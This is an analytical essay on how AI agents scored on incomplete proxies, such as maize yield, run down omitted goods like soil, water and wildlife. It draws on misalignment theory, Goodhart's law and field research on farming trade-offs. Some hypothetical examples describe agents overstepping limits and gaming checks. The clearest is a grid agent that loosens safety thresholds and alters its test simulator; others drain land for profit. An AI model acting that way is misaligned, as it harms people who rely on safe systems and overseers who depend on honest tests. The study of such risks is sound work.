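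Experience in Punjab and the Corn Belt suggests that monitoring ecological damage is not enough to prevent it. Indian officials publish groundwater data, and American scientists have mapped the Gulf's low-oxygen zone for four decades. Farmers kept pumping and fertilising because they made money from grain and mostly not from saving water or nitrogen. An agent that reads a nitrate sensor every hour but is scored only on maize yield would have no more reason than those farmers to change what it does.

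## Why an incomplete objective runs down what it omits

The officials and farmers in these histories pursued one output and lost others, but three cases cannot show whether such losses are accidental or predictable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses this question with a small mathematical model of a person and an AI agent. Its example is software that chooses which videos and posts people see, but the model applies equally well to a farm.

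### The model and its two theorems

The model describes the world as a list of numbers called attributes, one for each thing a person cares about. On a farm, these could be yield, soil, water and wildlife. A function U gives the total value of any state of the world, and it rises whenever an attribute rises. A second function, C, represents limited resources such as land and sunlight. It also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Once the farm reaches that limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

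The agent receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. It changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the limit allows, and it gives no weight to the attributes left out.

Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy includes yield but not wildlife, and the farm has settled with wildlife still above its minimum. The agent could then reduce wildlife slightly and use the freed resources to raise yield. This would raise the score, so the farm had not settled.

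Such an ending need not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is bad:

- If anyone pushes the farm far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. This is typical when each good matters less the more of it there is.
- At least one omitted good can fall so low that the farm is in serious trouble before the good reaches its minimum.

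If the first condition holds and an omitted good can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will eventually push the farm's total value below any given level, however low. Even in the highest-scoring state worth at least that much, the agent can raise the proxy score by giving up some of the omitted good, so the state with the highest score overall must be worth less than the given level. This result holds for any method of optimisation and any choice of goods to include, as long as the proxy omits at least one.

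### Four goods on one farm

Suppose yield, soil, water and wildlife count equally, so total value is their sum. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The land starts with a yield of 2 and the other three goods at 5, for a total of 17. The squares add up to only 79, so the land is producing less than it could, perhaps because the previous farmer planted late and used poor seed.

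An agent that maximises yield alone could use up this slack first. Yield rises to 5, nothing else changes, and the total reaches 20, the highest possible. After that, the agent can only raise yield by taking from the other goods. If they fall equally, the farm follows this path:

| Yield | Soil, water and wildlife (each) | Total value | Loss in the other goods per extra unit of yield |
|---|---|---|---|
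| 2 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 19.9 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 19.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 2.3 |
| 8.8 | 2.7 | 17.0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | no further gain possible |

The owner gets excellent results from this agent at first. Yield more than doubles with no loss of the other goods, so anyone who checks the soil or the stream finds them unchanged. The next unit of yield lowers the farm's total value by only 0.1, which no field survey would detect. The total does not drop below its starting level until yield passes about 8.8, by which point the agent has delivered 85 per cent of its eventual increase in yield. Most of the damage comes at the end, when producing the last unit of yield uses up all that remains of the other three goods.

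Adding more goods to the objective helps, but less than one might hope. If the agent maximises yield plus water, both end at about 7.1 and the total is 14.1. If it maximises yield, soil and water together, the total ends at 17.3, slightly better than at the start, but the wildlife is gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same limit of 100 for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being on a website. They tried every pair as the proxy, and each pair eventually left people worse off than before.

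### Paying for one task among several

Economists had reached a related conclusion about human workers three decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. It starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay makes teachers work harder, but it also shifts their attention from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to teaching what the test covers.

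In their starkest result, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is split between punctuality and detail. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality would shift all of the builder's attention to it, so the best contract has no bonus.

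In less extreme cases the best bonus depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose a landowner can measure a farm manager's work on yield accurately but can't measure work on soil care. As long as the manager does some of both, the best bonus per unit of yield work is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the owner of a little more work on yield and on soil care, respectively. C₁₂ and C₂₂ are how much an extra unit of yield work and an extra unit of soil care each add to the manager's cost of doing more soil care. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 6. Paying the full 10 would draw too much effort away from the soil. If the two jobs help each other and the ratio is −0.5, the best bonus is 14.

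Dubois (2001), in *Multitask moral hazard, incentive contracts and land value*, applied this reasoning to landlords who can neither watch their tenants nor commit to a long lease. Tenants then put an inefficient amount of effort into both crops and soil fertility. Whether the landlord should weaken or strengthen the reward for crops again depends on whether work on crops competes with work on soil fertility.

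*Moral Hazard* (Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, 2019) provides some field evidence from Uganda. The researchers worked with a charity that leased plots to 304 women in return for half the crop. After the women had signed, the researchers randomly chose some to keep three-quarters instead. These tenants produced 60 per cent more than those who kept half, and spent more than twice as much on fertiliser. Soil samples taken after two seasons showed no significant difference in nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium, organic matter or acidity. This could mean that yield and soil do not compete on these plots, or that the tenants had not yet reached the point where they do. Two seasons are too short to tell, and the paper does not rule out slower harm.

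Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers assets whose change in value nobody can measure, such as farmland. A worker who owns the asset can safely have strong incentives to produce, because any damage comes out of the worker's own wealth. An employee who uses someone else's asset should have weak incentives. A land-management agent resembles the employee, since it loses nothing when the soil declines. But a fixed wage has no good equivalent for software, because an agent trained on a constant score would learn nothing, whereas a builder on a flat fee still works from habit or pride. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that when performance is hard to measure, rules about what a worker may do can replace bonuses, and such rules can also be applied to an agent.

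A language model may have absorbed some of its owner's wishes from training, so it may care somewhat about goods that its score omits. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model this by giving each good that the score covers an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, and each good that it omits a weight of (1 − λ)w. Here w is how much the owner cares about the good, r is its weight in the score, and λ is how far the score, rather than the owner's real wishes, drives the agent. If the owner cares equally about yield and soil (w = 1 for both), but the score covers only yield (r = 1), then at λ = 0.8 the agent gives yield a weight of 1 and soil a weight of 0.2. Wang and Huang prove that an agent with limited effort neglects the omitted goods to some extent whenever λ is above zero.

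They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools. Five tools can be paired in 10 ways, and twenty in 190. A farm agent might spread a reasonable amount of fertiliser and open a sluice for a reasonable length of time, yet wash nitrogen into the stream by doing both on the same day. Unless owners check combinations as well as single actions, the share of the agent's effects that anyone evaluates shrinks as it gains tools.

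### Goodhart's law

These results are close relatives of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished, and all of them could occur on a farm:

- **Regressional:** the best score is partly luck. The field with the highest yield also had the best rain, so treating every field the same way disappoints.
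- **Extremal:** the measure works only within a normal range. Greener leaves indicate healthier wheat up to a point, and then they indicate too much nitrogen.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Good soil raises yield, but raising yield with fertiliser does not make the soil good.
- **Adversarial:** someone else exploits the measure. A seed company that knows how the agent ranks varieties could breed for the ranking.

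The harm depends partly on how strongly the agent optimises its objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when developers train large AI models, the score and true quality tend to agree at first. They diverge when strong optimisation leads to unusual outputs that the scoring system has rarely encountered.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the effect of maximising a proxy depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. Choosing the option with the highest score remains a good method if real differences in quality are more extreme than the errors. If the errors are more extreme, selecting harder for high scores stops helping and can eventually do harm. A satellite estimate of yield that is usually within a few per cent of the true figure is therefore fairly safe to maximise. A profit figure that is accurate in most years but ignores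 a contaminated well is much less safe, because its rare errors are enormous.

### Why a more capable agent can do worse

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens as an agent improves under a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, such as profit at harvest. The alternative is to score the agent's actions, for example by how closely they match what a good farmer would do.

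Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. The first knows nothing about the world and acts at random, so it achieves very little, good or bad, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. It will rearrange everything to suit that goal, and people would hate almost any such arrangement. They call a result catastrophic when it is worse than a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

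They then calculate how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. The amount grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. It also grows as each particular outcome becomes harder to attain, because the agent may be unable to reach the first good outcome on its list and need others. For software that runs a company's computer systems, they suggest that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, each taking perhaps terabytes to describe, which is more than any developer could supply.

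They give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on reducing power cuts. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. A less capable agent could not have done either. Similarly, a weak farm agent scored on profit might adjust the fertiliser, while a stronger one might discover that the most profitable plan is to drain every meadow and pump from an aquifer the neighbours share.

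Limited capability can be both safe and useful, a result that Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. In their proof, a single setting controls how far the agent may depart from harmless default behaviour to gain a higher score. Even when the objective can hold very little information, some combination of objective and setting gives a better expected result than the default, provided some default behaviours are better than others. Developers already do something similar when they keep a trained model close to an earlier version or stop training early. In the four-good example, the farm would reach its best possible total of 20 if the agent could raise yield only to 5, but its total would be 10 if the agent could raise yield to 10.

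The proof shows that a suitable limit exists but not what it is. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, or at least of those outside its own group. This assumption fits the choice of a potassium dose poorly, since 40 kilograms and 45 have nearly the same effect. The warning applies better to an agent with many tools and a large area, whose best-scoring plan might be unlike anything a farmer has tried.

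### Testing the premises on real land

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the agent can always trade a little of an omitted good for a little more yield. This assumption fails when yield depends on that good. Yield depends on soil, and field evidence suggests it sometimes depends on wildlife habitat. Suppose that in the four-good example yield can never exceed twice the soil figure. The agent then stops at a yield of 8.9 with soil at 4.5, because degrading the soil further would reduce the harvest. Water and wildlife still fall to zero, and the total is 13.4 instead of 10. An agent scored on yield therefore protects a good only as far as the harvest needs it, and only if it plans far enough ahead to recognize that need.

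Better technology can raise the limit. A new wheat variety or a more precise fertiliser spreader may give more grain without taking anything from the stream. If the limit in the example rises from 100 to 150, yield can reach 8.7 with the other goods untouched, and the total rises to 23.7. But an agent that maximises yield would continue to 12.2, leaving none of the other goods. The limit would have to reach 289 before this final state was worth as much as the original farm. Steady innovation could still keep the total rising for decades if it raised the limit faster than the agent used up the slack.

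Losses may also have a floor, as on the unfertilised wheat plot at Broadbalk. In the example the total cannot fall below 10, which could be an improvement on badly degraded land. If all four goods start at 2, the total is 8, and even an agent that pursues only its stated objective leaves the farm slightly better off by this measure. Theorem 2 is most worrying for goods without a tolerable minimum, such as drinking water, where the harm from the worst outcome could outweigh the value of all the wheat.

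Under these theorems, the goods most at risk are those that compete with yield, contribute little to later harvests and can decline severely. Clean water for a village downstream meets all three conditions. Soil meets fewer when the agent plans many years ahead, because later harvests depend on it. The theorems therefore do not prove that every yield-maximising agent ruins its land.

### Changing the objective as the land changes

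Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people review the proxy regularly and replace it as conditions change. At each review they should choose the goods with the highest sensitivity, defined as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of good i is the value of a little more of it, divided by the resources that would use. In the four-good example, this equals 1 divided by twice the good's current level. At the start, yield has a sensitivity of 0.25 and the others 0.10, so maximising yield is the right instruction. When yield reaches 5, all four sensitivities are equal and the agent should stop. If nobody intervenes until yield is 8, its sensitivity has fallen to 0.06 and that of the others has risen to 0.14, so the new proxy should name the other goods instead.

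Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves total value at each step under certain conditions. The agent must not waste resources, meaning it reduces an omitted good only to gain something the proxy includes. Without that assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately. The agent must also change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and it must not obstruct people who want to change its objective. If it can also hold the omitted goods constant, an idea related to penalizing side effects, repeated reviews lead to the best possible state. It remains an open question whether continual updating can prevent catastrophe in the harder setting that Marklund and colleagues study.

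The method allows the agent's objective to be incomplete, but the people who review it need a fairly complete picture. They don't have to put an exact value on every good, but they must know roughly how each one is doing and which matters most now. They also have to find out in time. An annual review is frequent enough for a fertiliser dose, but if nitrate takes ten years to reach the village well, reviewers will find nothing wrong for the first nine. In the model, people can also restore a good by including it in the next proxy, but this does not work after an irreversible action such as drainage.

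Even without delays, the right moment to change the objective is easy to miss. In the example, that moment comes when yield reaches 5. The harvest is then the best the owner has ever had, and the soil, water and wildlife are as they were at the start.

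## How much yield ecological goods cost in practice

On real land, the exchange rate between yield and the other goods varies with the crop, the place and the year, rather than being set by a formula as in the four-good example. Researchers estimate it by taking some land out of production or using less fertiliser, then measuring what happens to the harvest and the wildlife. One of the few trials to do this across a whole commercial farm began in 2005 at Hillesden, a 900-hectare arable estate on heavy clay in Buckinghamshire, England.

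### The Hillesden experiment

Pywell, Heard and colleagues (2015), in *Wildlife-friendly farming increases crop yield*, divided the estate into five blocks of 150 to 180 hectares. Each block contained three groups of fields, covering 50 to 60 hectares each, and the researchers assigned the groups at random to three treatments:

- **No habitat:** the farm cropped every field to its edge.
- **3 per cent of cropland:** each group of fields lost about 1.5 hectares to grass margins 6 metres wide and a small patch of plants that feed birds in winter.
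- **8 per cent of cropland:** each group lost about 4.4 hectares to patches of perennial wildflowers, more plants for birds and bees, and flower-rich margins.

Wheat covered about half the cropped area each year, and oilseed rape or field beans covered the rest. All three treatments received the usual fertilisers and pesticides. A meter on the combine harvester recorded the yield of 56 fields every year from 2006 to 2011. The researchers divided each yield by the regional average for that crop and year, or the national average for beans, so that a good season would not be mistaken for an effect of the habitat.

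The land still under crops yielded more in the 3 per cent treatment than in the control, and more again in the 8 per cent treatment. Average yields across the whole field, including the habitat, did not differ significantly. Beans did best, with whole-field yields 25 and 35 per cent above the control. Wheat and rape showed no significant change, although their averages were slightly lower. Over a five-year rotation with three years of wheat, one of rape and one of beans, all three treatments produced about the same food energy and income.

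That balance depends on the beans, which make up a fifth of the assumed rotation but typically covered only 13 per cent of Hillesden's cropland. It also leaves out the cost of sowing and tending the habitat.

Pywell and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that field edges are poor land, perhaps because of compacted soil, shade from hedges, weeds and pests. In the control fields, yields in the outer 9 metres were lower than in the rest of the field by 10 per cent for wheat, 26 per cent for beans and 38 per cent for rape. Taking such land out of production sacrifices little yield, but this cannot explain the bean results. If the 8 per cent of the field taken out had yielded 26 per cent less than the rest, removing it would have raised the average yield of the cropped land by only 2 per cent and cut the field's total output by 6 per cent.

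The other explanation is that insects from the new habitat helped the crop. Many bean plants need cross-pollination, and earlier experiments suggest that insects raise bean yields by about 30 per cent. Bees and predatory ground beetles were more abundant in the 8 per cent treatment. Yields didn't differ for the first three years, which fits the time insect populations need to grow. But beans in the 3 per cent treatment yielded 25 per cent more than the control even though bee numbers were no higher, so pollination probably doesn't fully explain that increase.

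According to *The Hillesden Experiment*, a page by UKCEH, the research centre that led the work, the benefits of pollination and pest control reached up to 50 metres into the crop. In a square field of 13 hectares, the average size at Hillesden, just over half the crop is more than 50 metres from the edge. Wheat doesn't need insect pollination, so it would benefit only from the pest control.

Bird numbers on the Hillesden estate rose by about a third between 2006 and 2016, compared with just under 13 per cent at other monitored farmland sites. But Hillesden is only one farm, and UKCEH notes that the land taken out of production there was unprofitable or difficult to farm. A farm with less land of that kind would have to take better land out of production.

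### Higher yield, lower profit

In a later trial that also measured costs, Woodcock, Cook and colleagues (2025) compared three fields on each of 17 English farms over four years (*Agroecological farming promotes yield and biodiversity but may require subsidy*). Farmers managed the first field as usual. The second had wildflower margins along at least half its perimeter, and cover crops over the winter before any spring-sown crop. The third also had flower strips through the crop every 96 metres and a single dressing of 30 tonnes of organic matter per hectare, mostly manure.

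Yields on the cropped area rose by 0.30 tonnes per hectare in the second field and 0.32 in the third, but annual profit fell by £84 per hectare in the second and £241 in the third. With the English subsidies then available, the second roughly broke even, while the third still earned £144 less than normal farming.

A rough calculation shows that the land lost to margins cancels the yield gain. On a square field of 11 hectares, the average in the trial, margins along half the perimeter take up 3.6 per cent of the land. If wheat normally yields 8 tonnes per hectare and the remaining land yields 8.3, the whole field still averages 8.0. The farmer harvests the same amount of grain but has paid for flower seed and cover crops. Adding three strips through the crop raises the land taken up to about 9 per cent and lowers the average to 7.6 tonnes.

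The ecological results were mostly positive. Earthworms, spiders, bees and hoverflies increased, and the third system stored more carbon in the soil. UKCEH (2025) announced that the methods had reduced aphids, but Woodcock and colleagues counted slightly more aphids in the third system, although predators ate more of them.

An agent scored on tonnes per cropped hectare would choose the flowers, but one scored on profit would reject them unless a subsidy paid for them. The ecological goods on these farms cost money, but in the simpler system they reduced grain production little or not at all.

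### Averages from hundreds of studies

Both trials tested small amounts of habitat on intensive farms. *Conventional land-use intensification reduces species richness and increases production* (Beckmann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2019) examined the opposite change, in which farmers and foresters try to produce more from land already in use by adding inputs or harvesting more intensively. It drew 157 comparisons of yield and 292 of the number of species from 115 studies that had measured both at the same sites.

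| Comparison | Change in yield | Change in number of species |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | +20.3% | −8.9% |
| Within low intensity | No clear change | No clear change |
| Low to medium intensity | +6.0%* | −7.7% |
| Within medium intensity | +84.9% | −22.9% |
| Medium to high intensity | +24.3% | −6.3%* |
| Low to high intensity | +28.8% | −12.1%* |
| Within high intensity | +15.2% | −6.1%* |
| Crops | +33.3% | −21.2% |
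| Grass and other fodder | +14.2%* | −12.4% |
| Wood | +18.6% | −1.6%* |

*The 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

Going from low to medium intensity was the worst trade-off, since it reduced the number of species without reliably raising yield. Intensifying within the medium class caused the largest loss of species but also by far the largest increase in yield, although the yield estimate rests on only 19 comparisons. The starred species losses are uncertain rather than absent. Within high-intensity systems, for example, the interval runs from a loss of 12.5 per cent to a gain of 0.8 per cent.

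The averages also obscure exceptions, since the number of species and the yield both rose in 71 of the 292 cases, 43 of them in forests. However, most forestry studies used the standing stock of saleable trees as a proxy for yield. The number of species is a weak proxy for ecological goods, because it stays the same if a common weed replaces a rare orchid, or if nine-tenths of the skylarks disappear. The plots were no larger than 3,600 square metres, so the results may not hold for a whole landscape.

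*Agricultural diversification promotes multiple ecosystem services without compromising yield* (Tamburini, Bommarco and colleagues, 2020) reports more encouraging results. It pooled 69 meta-analyses covering 5,160 studies and 41,946 comparisons between simpler farming and more diverse methods, such as longer rotations, mixed crops, hedgerows, manure and reduced ploughing. Converted to percentages, the average gains from the more diverse methods were about 40 per cent for biodiversity, 32 per cent for pollination, 26 per cent for pest control and 19 per cent for soil fertility. The average change in yield was 1 per cent, with a confidence interval from an 11 per cent loss to a 15 per cent gain.

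The finding of no effect on yield therefore holds on average but is a poor forecast for any one farm. Yields often fell under reduced ploughing and organic farming, and usually rose when farmers added crop species. Tamburini and colleagues were able to pair a change in yield with a change in another service in 111 cases. Both improved in 63 per cent of them, though the cases came from only about two dozen meta-analyses.

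A 2025 European meta-analysis, *Land-use impacts on crop yield*, found that more intensive management reduced the abundance and variety of bees. In its bee models, better pollination directly raised yields, but more intensive management did not. *India's agroecology programme, 'Zero Budget Natural Farming', delivers biodiversity and economic benefits*, a 2025 study of a programme that avoids synthetic chemicals, found no loss of yield compared with chemical farming. Several groups of birds declined as yields rose on the chemical farms, and the decline was weaker under the programme.

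The trade-off can be much steeper on grassland. For *Trade-off between pollinator-wildflower diversity & grassland yields* (2025), Balfour, Harris and colleagues spent two years surveying Park Grass at Rothamsted, the world's longest-running ecological experiment. Fertiliser raised the yield and sharply reduced the number and variety of flowers and pollinators. If the farmer with the wet meadow fertilised it, it would similarly produce more hay but probably fewer orchids.

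Across this evidence, yield and ecological goods both tend to gain where the crop needs insects, the soil is short of organic matter or the land taken out of production is poor. Yield and wildlife compete where the wildlife depends on infertile soil or unfarmed land.

### How long the owner waits

Some results depend on how long the trial runs. If the Hillesden experiment had ended after three years, it would have shown no yield benefit from habitat. *Ecological intensification to mitigate impacts of conventional intensive land use on pollinators* (2017) treats the delay as a warning that farms may produce less for a time before the benefits arrive.

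Suppose a change reduces the harvest by 5 per cent in each of the first three years and raises it by 3 per cent in every year after that. The farm recovers its losses by the end of year eight. A tenant with a five-year lease loses from this change, and an agent scored on five harvests gets a lower score for making it. An owner who stays for twenty years gains 36 per cent of one year's harvest.

Yield losses can also be delayed, as the spruce growers found. Woodcock and colleagues describe "intensification traps", in which the loss of pollinators and pest predators makes a farm depend on ever more chemicals. Burian, Kremen and colleagues (2024) study this feedback in *Biodiversity–production feedback effects lead to intensification traps in agricultural landscapes*. A short trial would record the early increase in yield and miss any later decline.

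### The land that replaces a lost harvest

All these comparisons cover only the farm or plot itself. The strongest argument for high yields is that if a farm produces less food to protect ecological goods, people will still want the missing food, and somebody may clear land elsewhere to grow it. Economists call this leakage, or displaced production.

Suppose the farmer switches all 200 hectares of arable land to methods that cut yields by 10 per cent. Replacing the lost grain would take another 20 hectares at the old yield, or 40 if the replacement land yields only half as much.

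Now suppose the gentler methods raise the number of breeding birds from 1 pair per hectare to 1.5, a gain of 100 pairs. If the 20 hectares were woodland with 8 pairs per hectare and become fields with 1, clearing them removes 140 pairs and leaves fewer birds overall. If they were a neglected field with 3 pairs per hectare, clearing them removes only 40. The result depends on what the 20 hectares held before. Counting pairs also treats a woodland bird and a farmland bird as equally valuable.

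The two ways of arranging the landscape are called land sharing and land sparing. Sharing makes farmland more hospitable to wildlife but usually lowers yields, so farming needs more land. Sparing raises yields on some land so that the rest can remain, or become, natural habitat. A fair comparison requires both to produce the same amount of food.

*Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss* (Balmford, Bateman and colleagues, 2025) brings together the studies that made this comparison for individual species. Researchers count each species in natural habitat and on farms with low and high yields, and measure yields at the same sites. They can then calculate how many individuals would live in the whole region under each plan. Ben Phalan and colleagues did this in 2011 for birds and trees in Ghana and India, and later teams covered places including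 Uganda, Kazakhstan, Mexico and England.

Most of the 1,766 species studied would have larger populations under land sparing. A typical species suffers most of its losses when land is first farmed, even at low yields, and raising yields from moderate to high removes few of the remaining individuals. Keeping a hectare of forest therefore saves far more individuals than farming an already intensive hectare slightly less intensively would bring back.

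Europe is a partial exception, because many of its wild species have come to depend on old, low-yield farming. The best plans there combine natural habitat and high-yield fields with a third kind of land, farmed lightly for those species. A wet hay meadow with orchids fits this third kind well, so the case for land sparing does not automatically justify draining it.

Balmford and colleagues acknowledge that other studies reach mixed conclusions, but argue that each lacks data on at least one of abundance, yields, high-yield farms or natural habitat. Requiring all of these data is reasonable, although the requirement comes from the researchers who developed the method. The results of studies that meet it also depend on which species the team counted and which habitat it assumed farming would replace.

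*Geography and availability of natural habitat determine whether cropland intensification or expansion* (2025) compares intensifying existing cropland with expanding it to produce the same extra amount of maize, soybean, wheat or rice. Which one harms biodiversity more depends on the region and on how much natural habitat is left there.

Imports can make leakage worse. Balmford and colleagues estimate that a tonne of food imported into Britain contributes about 2.1 times as much to extinctions as a tonne grown there. The ratio is 2.0 for potatoes but 1.1 for wheat, so an average for all food would badly overstate the harm from replacing the farmer's wheat with imports. Leakage also occurs with timber. China's 1997 ban on logging its natural forests eventually raised wood imports by 15 per cent, and Laimer (2026) warns that Europe could move damage abroad if it protects more of its forests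 without using less wood.

### Spared land and the price of food

Higher yields do not protect land by themselves. A farmer who doubles the harvest on one field may use the profit to clear another. Cheaper food also leads people to buy more, so some of the land saved is farmed after all. Balmford and colleagues call this a rebound. If higher yields could free 100 hectares but the rebound is 70 per cent, they free only 30. Re-analyses of the data from Ghana and India suggest that sparing remains better than sharing until the rebound exceeds roughly 70 per cent. Most studies find a smaller rebound, and cases where higher yields increased the total area farmed appear to be rare.

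Rebounds vary with the crop and the kind of help farmers receive. In Malawi, farmers given support to grow more maize cleared forest more slowly, but those given support to grow more tobacco did not. In Zambia, subsidised maize seed generally slowed clearing, but subsidised fertiliser slightly increased it.

Damien Beillouin and colleagues criticised the case for high yields on several of these grounds in 2025. They also cited an analysis of 43 papers on diversified farming as evidence that yield and biodiversity can rise together. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues replied in *Why a nuanced, pragmatic focus on yields is essential* (2025). They agree that land sparing needs legal protection, habitat management and the involvement of local communities. But they object that the 43 papers count species only on farmland, and that even there the most common result was more biodiversity and less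 yield.

Governments can link higher yields to habitat protection. In Benin, formal land rights encouraged smallholders to invest in their fields and reduced deforestation by a fifth. In a survey experiment, British farmers wanted higher payments for land sparing than for land sharing, but sparing did so much more for wildlife that the same benefit would cost the public about half as much. *Using the natural capital framework to integrate biodiversity* (2025) estimates that raising yields by just under 4 per cent, and turning the freed land into grassland where it helps biodiversity most, would provide the same benefit as 600,000 hectares of sharing. Spreading the habitat evenly would roughly halve that benefit.

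Prices also reduce the damage from a yield cut. When a farm sells less grain, the price rises very slightly, other growers produce more and buyers use less. In a simple market model, the share of the lost output that other growers replace is

share replaced = s / (s + d)

where s is the percentage by which growers increase output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If s is 0.3 and d is 0.2, growers replace 60 per cent. The 20 hectares become 12, and if a third of the extra grain comes from higher yields on existing fields, only 8 hectares of new land. Clearing 8 hectares of the woodland would cost 56 pairs of birds, so the gentler farm, with its gain of 100, now comes out ahead. Buyers who use less are not always wasting less, however. Some of them may be poor people eating less.

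### What one farm's agent can know about displacement

An agent can estimate fairly well how much output a decision gives up. Yield maps show which parts of a field produce least, and placing habitat there displaces less production to other land. Choosing these sites is probably the agent's most useful contribution, since it doesn't require guessing about world markets.

The agent cannot observe which land replaces the grain a farm stops growing. If the farmer keeps the 5-hectare meadow wet, the farm forgoes perhaps 40 tonnes of wheat in a world that harvests about 800 million tonnes a year. No sensor or price feed will link those tonnes to a field in another country. Many such shortfalls still add up, so the agent has to estimate their effect from economists' averages for the crop and region. A developer whose software runs thousands of farms can at least total their output and see whether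 a common rule is reducing it.

An agent scored on yield could also misuse the argument, since "someone will clear a forest instead" would justify draining almost anything. But under the same market model, if draining the meadow adds 5 hectares of wheat, prices fall slightly and other growers cut back by less than that. With the figures above, and assuming equal yields, they would leave about 2 hectares unfarmed. Nobody could say where those hectares are or whether anyone would protect them. The farm would give up 5 hectares of known meadow in exchange, and the village would still lose whatever the meadow does for its well.

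## What farm machines and AI agents are asked to optimise today

Most farm AI on sale in late 2026 does a narrow job, such as spotting weeds or steering a tractor, while people still make decisions such as whether to drain a meadow. Makers judge it mainly by output and cost. Matt Percy, head of technology commercialisation at the American machinery maker John Deere, told Daily (2026), in *Inside John Deere’s tech innovation strategy*, that the company holds itself accountable for improving customers' yield, productivity or costs. Executives gave investors almost the same list of aims on Deere & Co.'s *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

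The main types of system differ in what they sense and decide:

| System | What it senses | What it decides | Usual measures of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-guided sprayer | Green plants, and which of them are weeds | Which nozzles to open | Herbicide saved, weeds killed, yield |
| Driverless tractor | Its position and any obstacles | Route, speed, when to stop | Labour saved, area covered |
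| Variable-rate applicator | Crop biomass or leaf colour | Dose at each spot | Input costs, yield |
| Irrigation controller | Soil moisture, weather | When and how much to water | Yield, water and energy used |
| Advisory service | Field images, machine records | What to tell the farmer | Problems caught early, profit |
| Timber harvester | Length and thickness of each trunk | Where to cut it | Value of the logs |

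### Camera-guided spraying

Deere's See & Spray has the best public record of these systems. Cameras on the spray boom photograph the ground, and processors pick out weeds and open individual nozzles above them. According to a Deere press release (John Deere, 2025), customers used it on more than 5 million acres (about 2 million hectares) in 2025 and cut their use of non-residual herbicide, the kind that kills weeds already growing, by nearly 50 per cent. Deere says this saved nearly 31 million gallons of herbicide mix, although most of that mix is water. In August 2026 Deere & Co. reported savings above 50 per cent on "significantly more acres", and said that about a third of the North American sprayers on order included the system.

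The 2027 version of Deere's sprayer technology extends targeted spraying from crops such as maize and soybeans to wheat, barley, canola, sugar beet and edible beans (Doran, 2026, *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology*). It can also map weeds, crop canopy and the number of emerged maize seedlings, even when the farmer is spraying the whole field.

University researchers in Arkansas ran a three-year soybean trial on a scaled-down test machine from Blue River, the Deere subsidiary that developed the technology. Lovett (2025) reports in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* that the machine used 43 to 59 per cent less herbicide than blanket spraying, which broadly supports Deere's figure. The result depended heavily on the sensitivity setting, which controls how readily the machine classifies a green patch as a weed.

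At low sensitivity, the machine sprayed only larger weeds and used less herbicide. Soybean yields rose by about 270 kilograms per hectare, probably because the chemical injured fewer crop plants. But the weeds it missed set seed, and Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that resists many herbicides, increased by 280 per cent a year. At that rate, 100 plants would become about 5,500 in three years. The researchers estimated that correct use could save Arkansas growers between $1.6 million and $48 million a year, while misuse could cost them more than $60 million. Jason Norsworthy, who led the trial, recommends high sensitivity in most cases, because it gave results broadly comparable to blanket spraying and saved about $30 an acre over the season.

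Deere's pricing rewards the same short-term saving. Under a scheme introduced in 2025, customers pay $5 for each acre of growing crop that the machine leaves unsprayed, and $1 for each fallow acre. Deere therefore earns more when farmers apply less herbicide, a better incentive than a seller of chemicals has. But low sensitivity also leaves more land unsprayed. This could benefit both Deere and the farmer in the first season, but the farmer would face the extra pigweed in later years. Since 2026 customers have also been able to buy an unlimited annual licence, whose fee does not depend on the unsprayed area.

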